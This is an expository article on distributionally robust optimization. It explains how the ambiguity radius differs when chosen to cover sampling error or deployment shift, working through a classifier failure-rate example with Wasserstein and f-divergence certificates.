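# Ambiguity radii for sampling error and ambiguity radii for deployment shift

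## The three distributions and the ball drawn around the data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities behind the data are uncertain. Ordinary statistical learning picks the decision that does best on average over a sample, whereas DRO considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the sample, called the radius, and picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss. This worst-case value, usually called a certificate, is an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution within the radius.

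Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work followed Scarf in considering every distribution with given moments. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Later work turned to sets with a center, typically the data, and a radius the analyst can adjust.

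Analysts choose the radius to allow either for the error of learning from a finite sample or for a difference between the data and the conditions in which the decision will operate. These are different quantities, but a certificate built for sampling error is easy to misread as a bound on loss under changed conditions. To see why, it helps to distinguish the distributions involved.

### Three distributions

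The *empirical distribution* puts weight 1/n on each of the n observed cases, so the analyst knows it completely.

The *training distribution*, P, is the unknown distribution the sample came from. The name applies even when the sample is a test set that nobody trained anything on.

The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of cases that the system meets in use. It may equal P, or it may not.

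Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, place the three distributions in a cycle. Samples come from P, an analyst builds a model from the samples and uses it to make a decision, and the decision takes effect in an environment that may or may not follow P. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, call the training distribution the "source" and the deployment distribution the "target".

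The phrase "out-of-sample" refers to different distributions in different papers. Blanchet and colleagues use it for the deployment environment, while *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses "out-of-sample performance" for the expected cost on a fresh draw from P itself.

### A classifier tested on 10,000 cases

A *loss* is a number measuring how badly a decision turns out in a single case. The *expected loss* under a distribution Q, written E_Q[loss], is the average loss, with each case weighted by its probability under Q. If a classifier's loss is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, its expected loss is its failure rate.

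Suppose a classifier fails on 200 of 10,000 test cases, or 2%. Easy cases make up 95% of the total, and the classifier fails on 1% of them. Hard cases make up the other 5%, and it fails on 21% of them. In deployment, the share of hard cases may rise to 10%. If the failure rate for each kind of case stays the same, the overall failure rate becomes 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 21% = 3%.

| Per 10,000 cases | Easy, correct | Easy, failed | Hard, correct | Hard, failed | Failure rate |
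|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 9,405 | 95 | 395 | 105 | 2% |
| In deployment, with 10% hard cases | 8,910 | 90 | 790 | 210 | 3% |

For simplicity, we assume that the proportions in the sample equal those under P, so the true failure rate under P is also exactly 2%. In a real sample, the proportions would differ slightly from those under P. The analyst sees only the 10,000 cases, so she cannot know that the proportions match exactly here.

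### Two gaps

The empirical distribution differs from P because of *sampling error*. If the true failure rate is 2%, the number of failures in a sample of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so the observed failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. With a million cases, it would be 0.014 points.

*Deployment shift* is the difference between P and the deployment distribution. In the example, it adds one percentage point to the failure rate. It would add the same amount if the test had covered a million cases, because more data from P improve the estimate of P but do not bring P closer to the deployment distribution.

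Li and colleagues put both gaps into a single inequality. They start from *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard practice of choosing the decision with the smallest average loss on the sample, and ask how far its expected loss in deployment exceeds the smallest loss that any decision could achieve there. With high probability, the excess is at most the sum of:

- L × W(P, deployment), where W is the Wasserstein distance (defined below) and L limits how fast the loss can change as a case changes;
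- the best achievable loss under P minus the best achievable loss in deployment;
- a statistical error that falls in proportion to 1/√n.

The sample size n appears only in the last term. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so the true excess might be far smaller. Li and colleagues therefore add an example in which the excess reaches the shift term, up to the difference in best achievable losses. Their inequality also assumes that the loss varies gradually with the case, whereas a failure count jumps from 0 to 1, so the direct arithmetic above is better suited to the classifier.

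Data can also differ from reality because the sample contains outliers or measurement errors. Blanchet and colleagues assign that problem to robust statistics, which they distinguish from DRO by timing. Contamination happens before the decision, so the statistician can try to undo it by looking for the most favorable distribution that could lie behind the dirty data. A shift happens after the decision, when there is nothing to undo, so DRO prepares for the least favorable distribution. The two fields' estimators therefore adjust in opposite directions, although both fields use the word "robust".

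### Distance by reweighting

"Within a chosen distance of the sample" requires a definition of distance between distributions. Most work in the field uses one of two definitions, and a simple example shows how they differ. A workshop runs a machine on four days, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and the machine breaks down at 40 degrees and above. The empirical distribution puts weight 1/4 on each day.

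An *f-divergence* measures how far one distribution reweights another. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. If Q gives weight q₁, ..., qₙ to the n observed cases, then nqᵢ is the likelihood ratio for case i, meaning the factor by which Q multiplies its original weight of 1/n. The f-divergence of Q from the data is the average of f over these ratios:

D_f = (1/n) × [f(nq₁) + ... + f(nqₙ)].

Let Q double the weight of the 40-degree day to 1/2 and give each of the other three days 1/6. The ratios are 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The total variation distance, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, is 0.25. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, is about 0.14.

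The *chi-square divergence* uses f(t) = (t − 1)². Here it equals (1/4) × [1 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9] = 1/3. All the worked numbers that follow use this version. A radius is of little use without its formula, because definitions vary. Some texts put a factor of ½ in front, which halves every radius. The order of the two distributions also matters. Measuring the data's divergence from Q, instead of Q's from the data, gives 1/4.

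If Q gives any weight to a day at 44 degrees, which nobody observed, the chi-square divergence is infinite. Kuhn and colleagues explain that it is finite only if Q puts no weight where the reference distribution puts none. A chi-square ball around the four days therefore contains no distribution that gives weight to a day at 44 degrees, however large the radius. Not every f has this effect (total variation stays finite), but authors in the field often impose the restriction anyway, and around a sample it leaves only distributions on the observed cases.

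### Distance by moving

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. The usual analogy treats one distribution as a pile of sand and the other as the shape the sand should take. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Multiplying each amount of sand by the distance it travels and adding the results gives a total for the plan, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total over all plans.

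If the 40-degree day in the four-day example moves to 44, a quarter of the mass travels 4 degrees, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 degree. Doubling the weight of the 40-degree day instead gives a larger distance. Each of the other three days must then send 1/12 of the total mass to 40 degrees, and these portions travel 30, 20 and 10 degrees, so the distance is (30 + 20 + 10)/12 = 5 degrees.

| Change to the four days | Chi-square divergence | Wasserstein distance |
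|---|---|---|
| The weight of the 40-degree day doubles | 0.33 | 5 degrees |
| The 40-degree day becomes a 44-degree day | infinite | 1 degree |

So the two measures differ on which change is larger. A Wasserstein ball around a sample contains distributions on unobserved values, including continuous distributions. Unlike a chi-square ball, it also requires a distance between individual cases. That distance is obvious for temperatures, but for images or patient records it is a modeling choice that affects the results. In one regression result that Blanchet and colleagues review, the distance between cases with different values of the predicted outcome is infinite, so only the inputs can move.

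In the classifier example, the shift is an increase in the proportion of the hard cases already in the test. The chi-square divergence suits this example because reweighting the test cases describes that shift exactly. It would be unsuitable if the concern were a kind of case missing from the test.

### The ball and the certificate

The *ambiguity set*, or *ball*, of radius r is the set of all distributions Q whose distance from the empirical distribution is at most r. With the ball in hand, the two ways of choosing a decision are easy to set side by side:

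- ERM: choose the decision with the smallest average loss on the sample.
- DRO: choose the decision whose worst expected loss, over all Q in the ball, is smallest.

At radius zero the ball contains only the empirical distribution, and DRO reduces to ERM. At larger radii the two can disagree. Suppose a breakdown costs the workshop 1, and it can instead rent a reliable machine for 0.3 a day. On the four observed days its own machine costs 0.25 on average, so ERM keeps it. A distribution that gives the 40-degree day a weight of q has a chi-square divergence of at least (q − 1/4)²/(3/16) from the empirical distribution, so the largest q in a chi-square ball of radius 1/3 is 1/2. The worst expected loss of the workshop's own machine is therefore 0.5. The rented machine costs 0.3 under every distribution, so DRO rents it.

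The *certificate* is that worst expected loss, reported as an upper bound. It is 0.5 for the workshop's own machine and 0.3 for the decision that DRO selects. The term comes from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who use it for an upper bound on expected loss under P. They call the probability that this bound holds the certificate's *reliability*. When the decision is already fixed, as with the classifier that has just passed its test, the certificate is the worst failure rate over the ball.

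Certificates depend heavily on the choice of distance, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme example. P produces only the value 0, where the loss is 0, but the loss is 1 at any value above 0. Every sample then consists of zeros, so the empirical distribution equals P. Yet a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains a distribution with all its mass slightly above 0, so the certificate is 1. A chi-square ball around the same sample can only reweight observed values, and there is only one, so its certificate is 0 at every radius. The Wasserstein certificate is far too cautious if only 0 ever occurs, while the chi-square certificate is worthless if values drift even slightly in use.

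### Why a certificate bounds anything

Every certificate relies on the fact that it is the largest expected loss over the distributions in the ball (strictly, the supremum). *If a distribution lies in the ball, its expected loss is therefore at most the certificate.*

Probability enters this argument only through the claim that a particular distribution lies in the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compute a radius from the sample size so that the ball contains P with a stated probability, and their guarantee then follows from the line above. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, uses the same argument with a center that comes from a predictive model instead of the sample. The argument works for any center, as long as the distribution of interest falls within the radius.

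The distribution of interest can be anything too. The inequality holds for P or the deployment distribution if that distribution is in the ball, but it doesn't limit the loss under a distribution outside the ball. An analyst can compute the radius from the sample size or choose it with a particular shift in mind, and either way the certificate is a single percentage with the same name.

Someone who receives such a percentage for the classifier probably wants to know how often it will fail in use, where the failure rate may be 3%. But the test cases came from a distribution under which the rate is 2%. How large must the radius be for the certificate to cover failures in use, as its reader thinks it does?

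## Radii chosen so that the ball contains the training distribution

A certificate bounds the expected loss under every distribution in the ball, so an analyst who wants a bound under P can make the ball large enough to contain P. A radius that does this with a stated probability, such as 95%, is a *coverage radius*. It is meant to allow for sampling error. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) presents DRO as a remedy for the "adverse impact of sampling errors".

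Since P is unknown, the analyst cannot measure its distance from her sample, so she needs a theorem that bounds this distance for every P in some broad class.

### From a concentration bound to a radius

A *concentration bound* limits the probability that a random quantity strays far from its target. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take theirs from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. It applies when P has *light tails*, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Write a single case as a list of m numbers, ξ, and let ‖ξ‖ be its length. The condition is that, for some exponent a > 1, the expectation

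A = E_P[exp(‖ξ‖^a)]

is finite. Every distribution on a bounded region satisfies it, and so does a normal distribution (with a below 2). A lognormal distribution, a common model of incomes, does not.

Now let W be the Wasserstein distance between P and the empirical distribution of n independent draws. The probability that W is at least ε is then at most

- c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(m, 2)) if ε ≤ 1,
- c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^a) if ε > 1.

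The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and m. (The case m = 2 needs an extra logarithmic factor.)

To find the radius, set the bound equal to β, the error probability the analyst will accept, and solve for ε. The first line gives c₂ n ε^max(m, 2) = log(c₁/β), so

ε = [log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n)]^(1/max(m, 2)).

This formula holds when n is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, or equivalently, when the radius it gives is at most 1. For smaller samples, the exponent is 1/a.

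The radius is large enough that P lies in the ball with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever P lies in the ball, the expected loss under P is at most the certificate. So the certificate bounds the expected loss under P with probability at least 1 − β.

If the ball contains P, the bound holds for all decisions at once, including one the analyst chose by looking at the same data. This matters because a decision that minimizes the average loss on a sample usually looks better on that sample than it really is, a bias that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the optimizer's curse. They use the same property to bound the probability that a portfolio chosen from the data will beat the three riskiest assets in the market, even though that event depends on the data.

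The proof does rely on three premises:

- *The cases are independent draws from one P.* If many of the 10,000 test cases are near-copies of one another, they carry less information than n suggests, and the radius is too small.
- *The analyst knows the tail constants.* She needs values for a and A to compute c₁ and c₂, and the sample cannot establish them. The average of exp(‖ξ‖^a) over a finite sample is always finite, however heavy the tails of P. She has to get a bound from elsewhere, for instance from the physical range of a sensor.
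- *P does not change.* The theorem concerns the distance between the sample and the distribution that produced it. The resulting bound applies to future cases only if they come from P as well.

Fournier and Guillin also prove a bound without the light-tail condition, for distributions with only a limited number of finite moments. Part of the error probability then falls as a power of ε instead of exponentially, so high confidence requires a much larger radius.

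### What the probability ranges over

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn define the probability in their guarantee over datasets of n independent draws from P. Before it is drawn, the dataset is random, and so are the ball, the decision and the certificate computed from it.

Suppose many teams each draw their own 10,000 cases from P and build a ball with β = 5%. In the long run, at least 95% of the balls will contain P. The 95% refers to repeated sampling from the same P, so it is not the probability that the classifier's failure rate will stay below the certificate next year. Calculating that probability would require a probability distribution over future environments, which the theorem does not include.

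A higher confidence level does not make the radius much larger, because β enters only through a logarithm. If c₁ = 1, for example, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the radius by 1.52 in one dimension and by 1.09 in ten.

For any fixed β, the radius tends to zero as n grows. Blanchet and colleagues consider this natural when the concern is overfitting, since uncertainty about P disappears with enough data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the analyst lowers β at a suitable rate, such as exp(−√n), and the loss meets some regularity conditions, the certificate approaches the smallest expected loss that any decision can achieve under P. Whenever the ball contains P, every distribution in it is at most two radii from P by the triangle inequality, so with enough data the ball contains only distributions close to P.

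### How slowly the radius shrinks

The sample size enters the formula as n^(−1/max(m, 2)). The radius therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in one dimension, like the standard error of an average, and far more slowly in higher dimensions.

| Numbers per case (m) | Radius after collecting ten times more data | Data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 of the old radius | 4 times as much |
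| 3 | 0.46 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.98 | about 10³⁰ times |

A small grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has m = 784. Ten times more images would reduce the radius by about 0.3%.

Fournier and Guillin show that for some distributions no proof could give a faster rate. Let P be uniform on a cube, and divide the cube into n equal small cubes. Each small cube contains none of the n draws with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, so typically more than a third of them are empty. Turning the sample into P requires moving mass into every empty cube, over distances comparable to the side of a small cube, which is proportional to n^(−1/m). With 10,000 draws in ten dimensions, that side is still 40% of the side of the whole cube.

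The floor at 1/√n comes instead from chance imbalance in the sample. If P puts probability 1/2 on each of two points, the sample will rarely split exactly in half. The surplus probability at one point must be moved to the other, and its expected size is proportional to 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

Because the rate is slow, a certificate can need a large radius even with many samples. For example, let P be uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Wherever 10,000 sample points fall, the balls of radius r around them cover at most 10,000 × 2.55 × r¹⁰ of the cube's volume, so the average distance from a random point of the cube to the nearest sample point is at least 0.33. The Wasserstein distance from the sample to P is at least as large, so a Wasserstein ball centered on the sample must have a radius of at least 0.33 to contain P.

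Suppose the loss is the first of the ten numbers. Its expected value under P is 0.5, and its average over 10,000 draws has a standard error of 0.003. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that for a convex loss on an unrestricted space, the certificate equals the sample average plus the radius times the steepness of the loss. The steepness here is 1, so the certificate is about 0.83 or more, which exceeds the expected loss by more than a hundred times the standard error.

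The reason is that a coverage radius has to account for many losses other than hers. The Wasserstein distance has a second definition, equivalent to the first: it is the largest difference between the expected values of any function under the two distributions, among all functions with slope at most 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest observed case. Its average on the sample is 0, and its expected value under P is at least 0.33. Nobody would use it as a loss, but a ball that contains P must be wide enough for it. (A bound on one particular loss can manage with a much smaller ball.)

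Some high-dimensional distributions are easier to cover. With the two-point distribution, the sample can approach P at rate 1/√n even when each case consists of a thousand numbers. Fournier and Guillin also cite a result that distributions concentrated on a set of zero volume, such as a curved surface, converge faster than n^(−1/m). Images may well be closer to such distributions than to a uniform distribution over all possible pixel values. But the formula contains only m, the tail constants, n and β. As Guo notes, it does not depend on the geometry of the observed data, so the analyst gets the same radius in either case.

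Further assumptions about P can help. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the shrinkage in high dimension "excessively slow" and propose a remedy for when P is made up of independent parts, such as disturbances that act on separate robots. They build a ball for each part and combine one distribution from each ball into a joint distribution. With ten independent one-dimensional parts, every ball shrinks at rate 1/√n. The confidence levels multiply, so each ball needs about 99.5% coverage for the whole set to reach 95%. If the parts are in fact dependent, P is not a product of separate distributions and cannot belong to the set.

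Chaouach and colleagues also see a reason to want coverage despite its drawbacks, because some control problems require solving a series of different optimization problems under the same uncertainty. A ball that contains P works for all of them, unlike a radius tailored to one loss.

### Coverage with finitely many categories

A chi-square ball around a sample contains only reweightings of the observed cases, so it cannot contain a continuous training distribution P at any radius. It can contain P if every case falls into one of finitely many categories.

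Suppose there are d categories, with unknown probabilities under P. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, use a classical large-sample result. For a smooth f, the f-divergence of P from the observed frequencies, multiplied by 2n/f″(1), approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. (This is the distribution of a sum of d − 1 squared standard normal variables. It has d − 1 terms because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one is not free.) A radius with approximate coverage 1 − β is therefore

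r = f″(1)/(2n) × (the 1 − β quantile of that distribution).

For f(t) = (t − 1)², the second derivative f″(1) is 2, and the radius is just the quantile divided by n.

Suppose the 10,000 test cases come from seven sources, and the analyst records for each one whether the classifier was correct, raised a false alarm or missed something. That makes 21 categories and 20 degrees of freedom. The 95% chi-squared quantile is 31.4, so the radius is 31.4/10,000 = 0.0031.

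To find the certificate, consider how to raise the failure rate from 2% to some higher q with the least divergence. The best way is to multiply the weights of all failures by the same factor, which costs a divergence of (q − 0.02)²/(0.02 × 0.98). Setting this equal to 0.0031 gives

q = 0.02 + √(0.0031 × 0.0196) = 0.028.

The certificate is 2.8%.

The margin of 0.8 percentage points shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a test with 100,000 cases would reduce it to 0.25 points. This rate is much faster than the Wasserstein rate in high dimension, but the radius also depends on the number of categories. A chi-square variable has a mean equal to its degrees of freedom, so the radius grows roughly in proportion to d. If the analyst had sorted the same cases into just four categories (easy or hard, correct or failed), the quantile would be 7.8 and the certificate 2.4%. The test contains the same 200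 failures either way, but the certificate is higher with more categories because the ball must cover more details of P. Dividing each of ten continuous variables into ten intervals would produce ten billion categories.

Finer categories also make the approximation less accurate. With 70 sources, the 200 failures would be split among 140 failure categories, about 1.4 per category. If the failures were spread evenly under P, roughly a quarter of these categories would be empty in the sample. If any category with positive probability under P is empty, the chi-square divergence of P from the sample is infinite, and no ball of finite radius contains P. Ben-Tal and colleagues call their sets approximate confidence sets because the underlying result holds only as n goes to infinity. The formula is reliable when every category contains many cases.

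As with independent parts, the ball can be smaller if a model with fewer than d − 1 free parameters describes P. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the number of parameters then replaces d − 1 as the degrees of freedom. Suppose the classifier's rates of false alarms and misses are the same at all seven sources. Six parameters then describe how the cases divide among the sources, and two more describe the outcomes. With eight degrees of freedom, the quantile is 15.5 and the certificate drops to about 2.6%.

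### Radii picked by bootstrap or cross-validation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a coverage radius but recommend against using it in practice. One can compute c₁ and c₂ from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but the resulting ball is larger than necessary, and P falls outside it with a probability far below β. The formula also uses only the sample size, not the data themselves. They suggest using the data to choose the radius, and they tested several ways of doing so in a simulated portfolio problem.

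An investor divides her capital among ten assets, where riskier assets offer higher average returns. Her objective combines the average loss with ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. The returns follow a normal distribution that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn specified themselves, so they could calculate how each portfolio would really perform under P. They repeated the experiment on 200 independent training samples and compared three methods:

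- *Holdout.* Build portfolios at many candidate radii from 80% of the sample, and keep the radius whose portfolio does best on the remaining 20%.
- *Five-fold cross-validation.* Split the sample into fifths, run the holdout method with each fifth in turn as the validation set, and average the five radii.
- *Bootstrap.* Draw 50 new samples of size n from the original sample, with replacement. Each omits about a third of the original cases, which then serve for validation. Keep the smallest radius whose certificate exceeds the validation loss in a target share of the 50 trials.

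The radii chosen by all three methods shrank at a rate of about n^(−1/2), whereas the theoretical rate for ten assets is n^(−1/10). At these rates, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the chosen radius to 10% of its original size but the theoretical radius only to 63%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the theoretical rate is too pessimistic in practice. They add that n^(−1/2) is probably the best possible rate, because the sample average loss converges to the true expected loss no faster than that, even for a single fixed portfolio.

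Even with the smaller radii, the bootstrap certificates exceeded the true loss noticeably more often than the 90% and 75% targets required. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suspect that the overlap between the 50 resamples biases the radius upward. The other two methods, a single holdout and five-fold cross-validation, select the radius for performance rather than reliability, so their certificates can be less reliable. Five-fold cross-validation produced considerably more reliable certificates than the holdout.

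In a second experiment, they fixed the portfolio and bounded the probability that it would beat the three riskiest assets. The cross-validated radii shrank even faster. They conjecture that without a decision to optimize, the radius has to compensate only for noise, not for the optimizer's curse. The fixed portfolio is closer to the case of a classifier that has already passed its test.

These results come from one simulated market with normal returns, and the bootstrap has no theorem comparable to the one for the coverage radius. In Guo's more recent experiments on inventory problems, simulated portfolios and real financial data, calibrating the radius to data could make certificates more reliable, but it did not consistently produce smaller radii or better decisions.

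Cross-validation has the same limits as the theory. It judges a radius by results on cases the optimizer has not seen, but those cases come from the same sample as the others, and therefore from P. In the classifier example, the test set has 500 hard cases among 10,000, so each fifth of it has about 100 among 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 9. If 10% of deployment cases were hard, a batch of 2,000 would have about 200. A random split would essentially never produce such a fold. Almost all bootstrap samples of 10,000 cases would contain between 430 and 570 hard cases, compared with 1,000 at the 10% rate. The radius that works best on these samples is therefore the best radius for P, whatever the mix of cases in deployment.

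## Small f-divergence balls are confidence bounds with a variance penalty

A coverage radius has to allow for errors in the estimated probability of every category. The analyst with the tested classifier needs a much smaller radius, since she only wants to bound its failure rate. Statisticians usually bound an average with an upper confidence limit, which is the sample average plus a multiple of the standard error. A small f-divergence ball gives nearly the same bound, and its radius can be less than a tenth of the 0.0031 needed to cover 21 categories.

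### The worst way to reweight a sample

Let z₁, ..., zₙ be the losses on the n observed cases, z̄ their average, and s² their variance, meaning the average of (zᵢ − z̄)². The certificate is the largest weighted average q₁z₁ + ... + qₙzₙ over all weights in the chi-square ball of radius r. Blanchet and colleagues picture an adversary who can change the importance of each case, but only by a limited amount overall.

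Write each weight as qᵢ = (1 + tᵢ)/n, so that tᵢ is the proportional change in the weight of case i. The ball then imposes three conditions:

- The weights add up to 1, so the average of the tᵢ is 0.
- The chi-square divergence is the average of tᵢ², so this average is at most r.
- No weight is negative, so every tᵢ is at least −1.

The weighted average equals z̄ plus the average of tᵢzᵢ. Because the tᵢ average to 0, subtracting z̄ from every loss makes no difference to that second term:

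weighted average = z̄ + average of tᵢ(zᵢ − z̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average squares here are at most r and exactly s², so

weighted average ≤ z̄ + √(r s²).

The two sides are equal when the adversary uses the whole budget and makes each tᵢ proportional to zᵢ − z̄, which means tᵢ = √r (zᵢ − z̄)/s. This shifts weight from cases with below-average losses to cases with above-average losses.

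These weights belong to the ball only if none of them is negative. The case with the smallest loss, z_min, loses the most weight, so the condition is

√r (z̄ − z_min)/s ≤ 1, or equivalently r ≤ s²/(z̄ − z_min)².

When it holds, the certificate is exactly z̄ + √(r s²). For the classifier, z_min = 0, z̄ = 0.02 and s² = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the formula is exact up to a radius of 49, where the certificate reaches 100%.

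The formula is too high at larger radii. Suppose a decision has losses of 0, 10, 10 and 10 in four cases. The average is 7.5 and the variance is 18.75, so the formula is exact up to r = 1/3. At r = 1/2 it gives 10.6, more than the largest loss, because it puts a weight of about −0.06 on the case with no loss. The true certificate is 10, with zero weight on that case.

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) bounds this error. If the losses span a range of M, the certificate is at most M × r below the formula. (The paper's chi-square divergence includes the factor of ½.) When r is proportional to 1/n, the error shrinks as 1/n, while the margin √(r s²) shrinks only as 1/√n.

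The margin grows with the square root of the radius, so doubling the radius raises the margin by 41%. It depends on how much the loss varies within the sample, whereas the Wasserstein margin for a convex loss depends on how steep the loss is.

### Other smooth divergences

The derivation relied on the chi-square divergence having a parabola for its f. Other smooth functions also look like parabolas near t = 1, and a small ball contains only likelihood ratios near 1. By Taylor's formula,

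f(1 + t) = f(1) + f′(1) t + ½ f″(1) t² + smaller terms.

The first term is 0 by definition, and the second averages to 0 because the tᵢ average to 0. The divergence is therefore approximately ½ f″(1) times the average of tᵢ². If f″(1) = 2, this is the chi-square divergence.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, turn the approximation into a theorem. They scale f so that f″(1) = 2 and use a radius of ρ/n, where ρ stays fixed as the sample grows. If the loss has a finite variance Var under P, the certificate is

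z̄ + (1 + o(1)) √(ρ Var/n),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as n increases.

The approximation requires the radius to shrink as n grows. The changes in weight are roughly √(ρ/n) (zᵢ − z̄)/s, and if the variance is finite, even the largest of them tends to 0. All the likelihood ratios then fall where f is nearly a parabola, and no weight comes close to being negative. If the loss also varies gradually with the decision, and the set of possible decisions is closed and bounded, the approximation holds for all decisions at once.

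For the classifier, the choice of f hardly matters. These are the certificates at a radius of 0.00027 (explained below), when the ball contains only reweightings of the observed cases:

| Divergence | f(t) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | 2.230% |
| Kullback–Leibler, doubled | 2(t log t − t + 1) | 2.235% |
| Empirical likelihood | −2 log t + 2t − 2 | 2.239% |
| Chi-square of the data from Q | (t − 1)²/t | 2.244% |

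Several groups arrived at the variance penalty at about the same time. According to Duchi and colleagues, Henry Lam independently derived similar expansions for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and for empirical likelihood. The expansions by Duchi and colleagues cover other divergences and some kinds of dependent data. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also credit Gotoh, Kim and Lim. The variance penalty is one case of a broader relationship between worst cases and penalties, which Kuhn and colleagues' survey covers under "Regularization by Robustification".

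### Why a one-sided 95% bound uses 2.71

It remains to choose ρ. Take a decision that the analyst fixed before seeing the data, and let μ be its expected loss under P. With a radius of ρ/n, the certificate is an upper bound on μ when μ ≤ z̄ + s√(ρ/n), which rearranges to

√n (μ − z̄)/s ≤ √ρ.

The left side is the error of the sample average, measured in standard errors. By the central limit theorem, it is approximately standard normal. A standard normal variable is below 1.645 with probability 95%, so √ρ = 1.645 and ρ = 2.71.

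This number is also a chi-square quantile, because the square of a standard normal variable has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A two-sided 95% interval fails if the error is too large in either direction, so its ρ is the 95% quantile of that distribution, 3.84. An upper bound fails only if μ is too high, so a 95% upper bound can use the interval that leaves 5% in each tail, whose ρ is the 90% quantile, 2.71. In general, Duchi and colleagues use the 1 − 2α quantile for a one-sided bound with error probability α.

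For the classifier, the radius is 2.71/10,000 = 0.00027, and the certificate is

0.02 + √(0.00027 × 0.0196) = 0.0223,

or 2.23%. The textbook upper confidence limit, 2% plus 1.645 standard errors of 0.14 points, is the same number. The exact binomial limit, which avoids the normal approximation, is about 2.25%.

The worst case in this ball raises the weight of each failure by √0.00027 × 0.98/0.14, or 11.5%, and lowers the weight of each correct case by about 0.2%, so the 200 failures count as 223 and the 9,800 correct cases as 9,777.

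A radius that makes the certificate an upper bound on the loss under P with a stated probability is a *certificate radius*. Here it needs only one degree of freedom, compared with 20 for coverage of the 21 categories, because sampling error can affect the bound only through one number, the average loss. (A ball this small usually does not contain P, but the argument above never required it to.)

The difference is even larger in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a ten-dimensional cube, the Wasserstein ball that covered P gave a certificate of about 0.83 or more for an expected loss of 0.5. With the same 10,000 draws, the chi-square ball with ρ = 2.71 gives about 0.505, and its formula does not involve the dimension of the data.

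The certificate also stays within the range of the observed losses, while a plain normal limit can fall outside it. With 98 failures in 100 cases, the normal limit is 100.3% and the certificate is 100%. But staying within that range can also be a weakness. If a classifier passed all 10,000 tests, every reweighting of them would contain no failures, so the certificate would be 0 at any radius, although the exact binomial limit is 0.03%. The formula therefore needs enough failures in the sample for the normal approximation to be reasonable.

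A small radius, like a coverage radius, relies on independent cases. Duchi and colleagues work out the effect of dependence for sequences in which the influence of past cases fades quickly. Positive correlation between successive losses makes the sample average less reliable, but the certificate accounts only for the variance of individual losses. Suppose successive losses have a correlation of 1/3, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step. The variance of the average is then double what it would be with independent losses, and a nominal 95% bound holds only about 88% of the time. One of their remedies is to divide the sequence into blocks and estimate the real variability from the differences between blocks.

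If the analyst uses the data to choose among decisions, she can compute the smallest certificate among them. Duchi and colleagues show that this is an upper bound on the smallest expected loss that any decision achieves under P, with a probability that tends to 95% when ρ = 2.71. Their proof requires a single best decision. If two decisions were equally good and had independent losses, the smaller certificate would be an upper bound only if both certificates were, which would happen with a probability of about 0.95², or 90%.

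### The link to empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood, a method Art Owen developed well before the recent work on DRO, produces the same kind of bound from a different starting point. Suppose only the observed cases can occur, with probabilities q₁, ..., qₙ. The probability of drawing the observed sample is then the product of the qᵢ, which is largest when they all equal 1/n. Dividing by that maximum gives the relative likelihood of these probabilities, which is the product of the nqᵢ.

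Owen's confidence interval for a mean consists of the weighted averages whose weights have a high enough relative likelihood, specifically those for which

−2 log(nq₁) − ... − 2 log(nqₙ) ≤ ρ.

Dividing both sides by n gives an f-divergence ball with f(t) = −2 log t and radius ρ/n. (The version in the table adds 2t − 2, which averages to 0.) The certificate over this ball is therefore the upper end of Owen's interval. Owen proved that the smallest value of the left side, over all weights that give the true mean, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the same quantiles apply.

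A radius of ρ = 2.71 means that the ball contains every reweighting under which the observed sample is at least exp(−2.71/2), or 26%, as likely as under equal weights. The classifier's highest failure rate under any of these reweightings is 2.239%.

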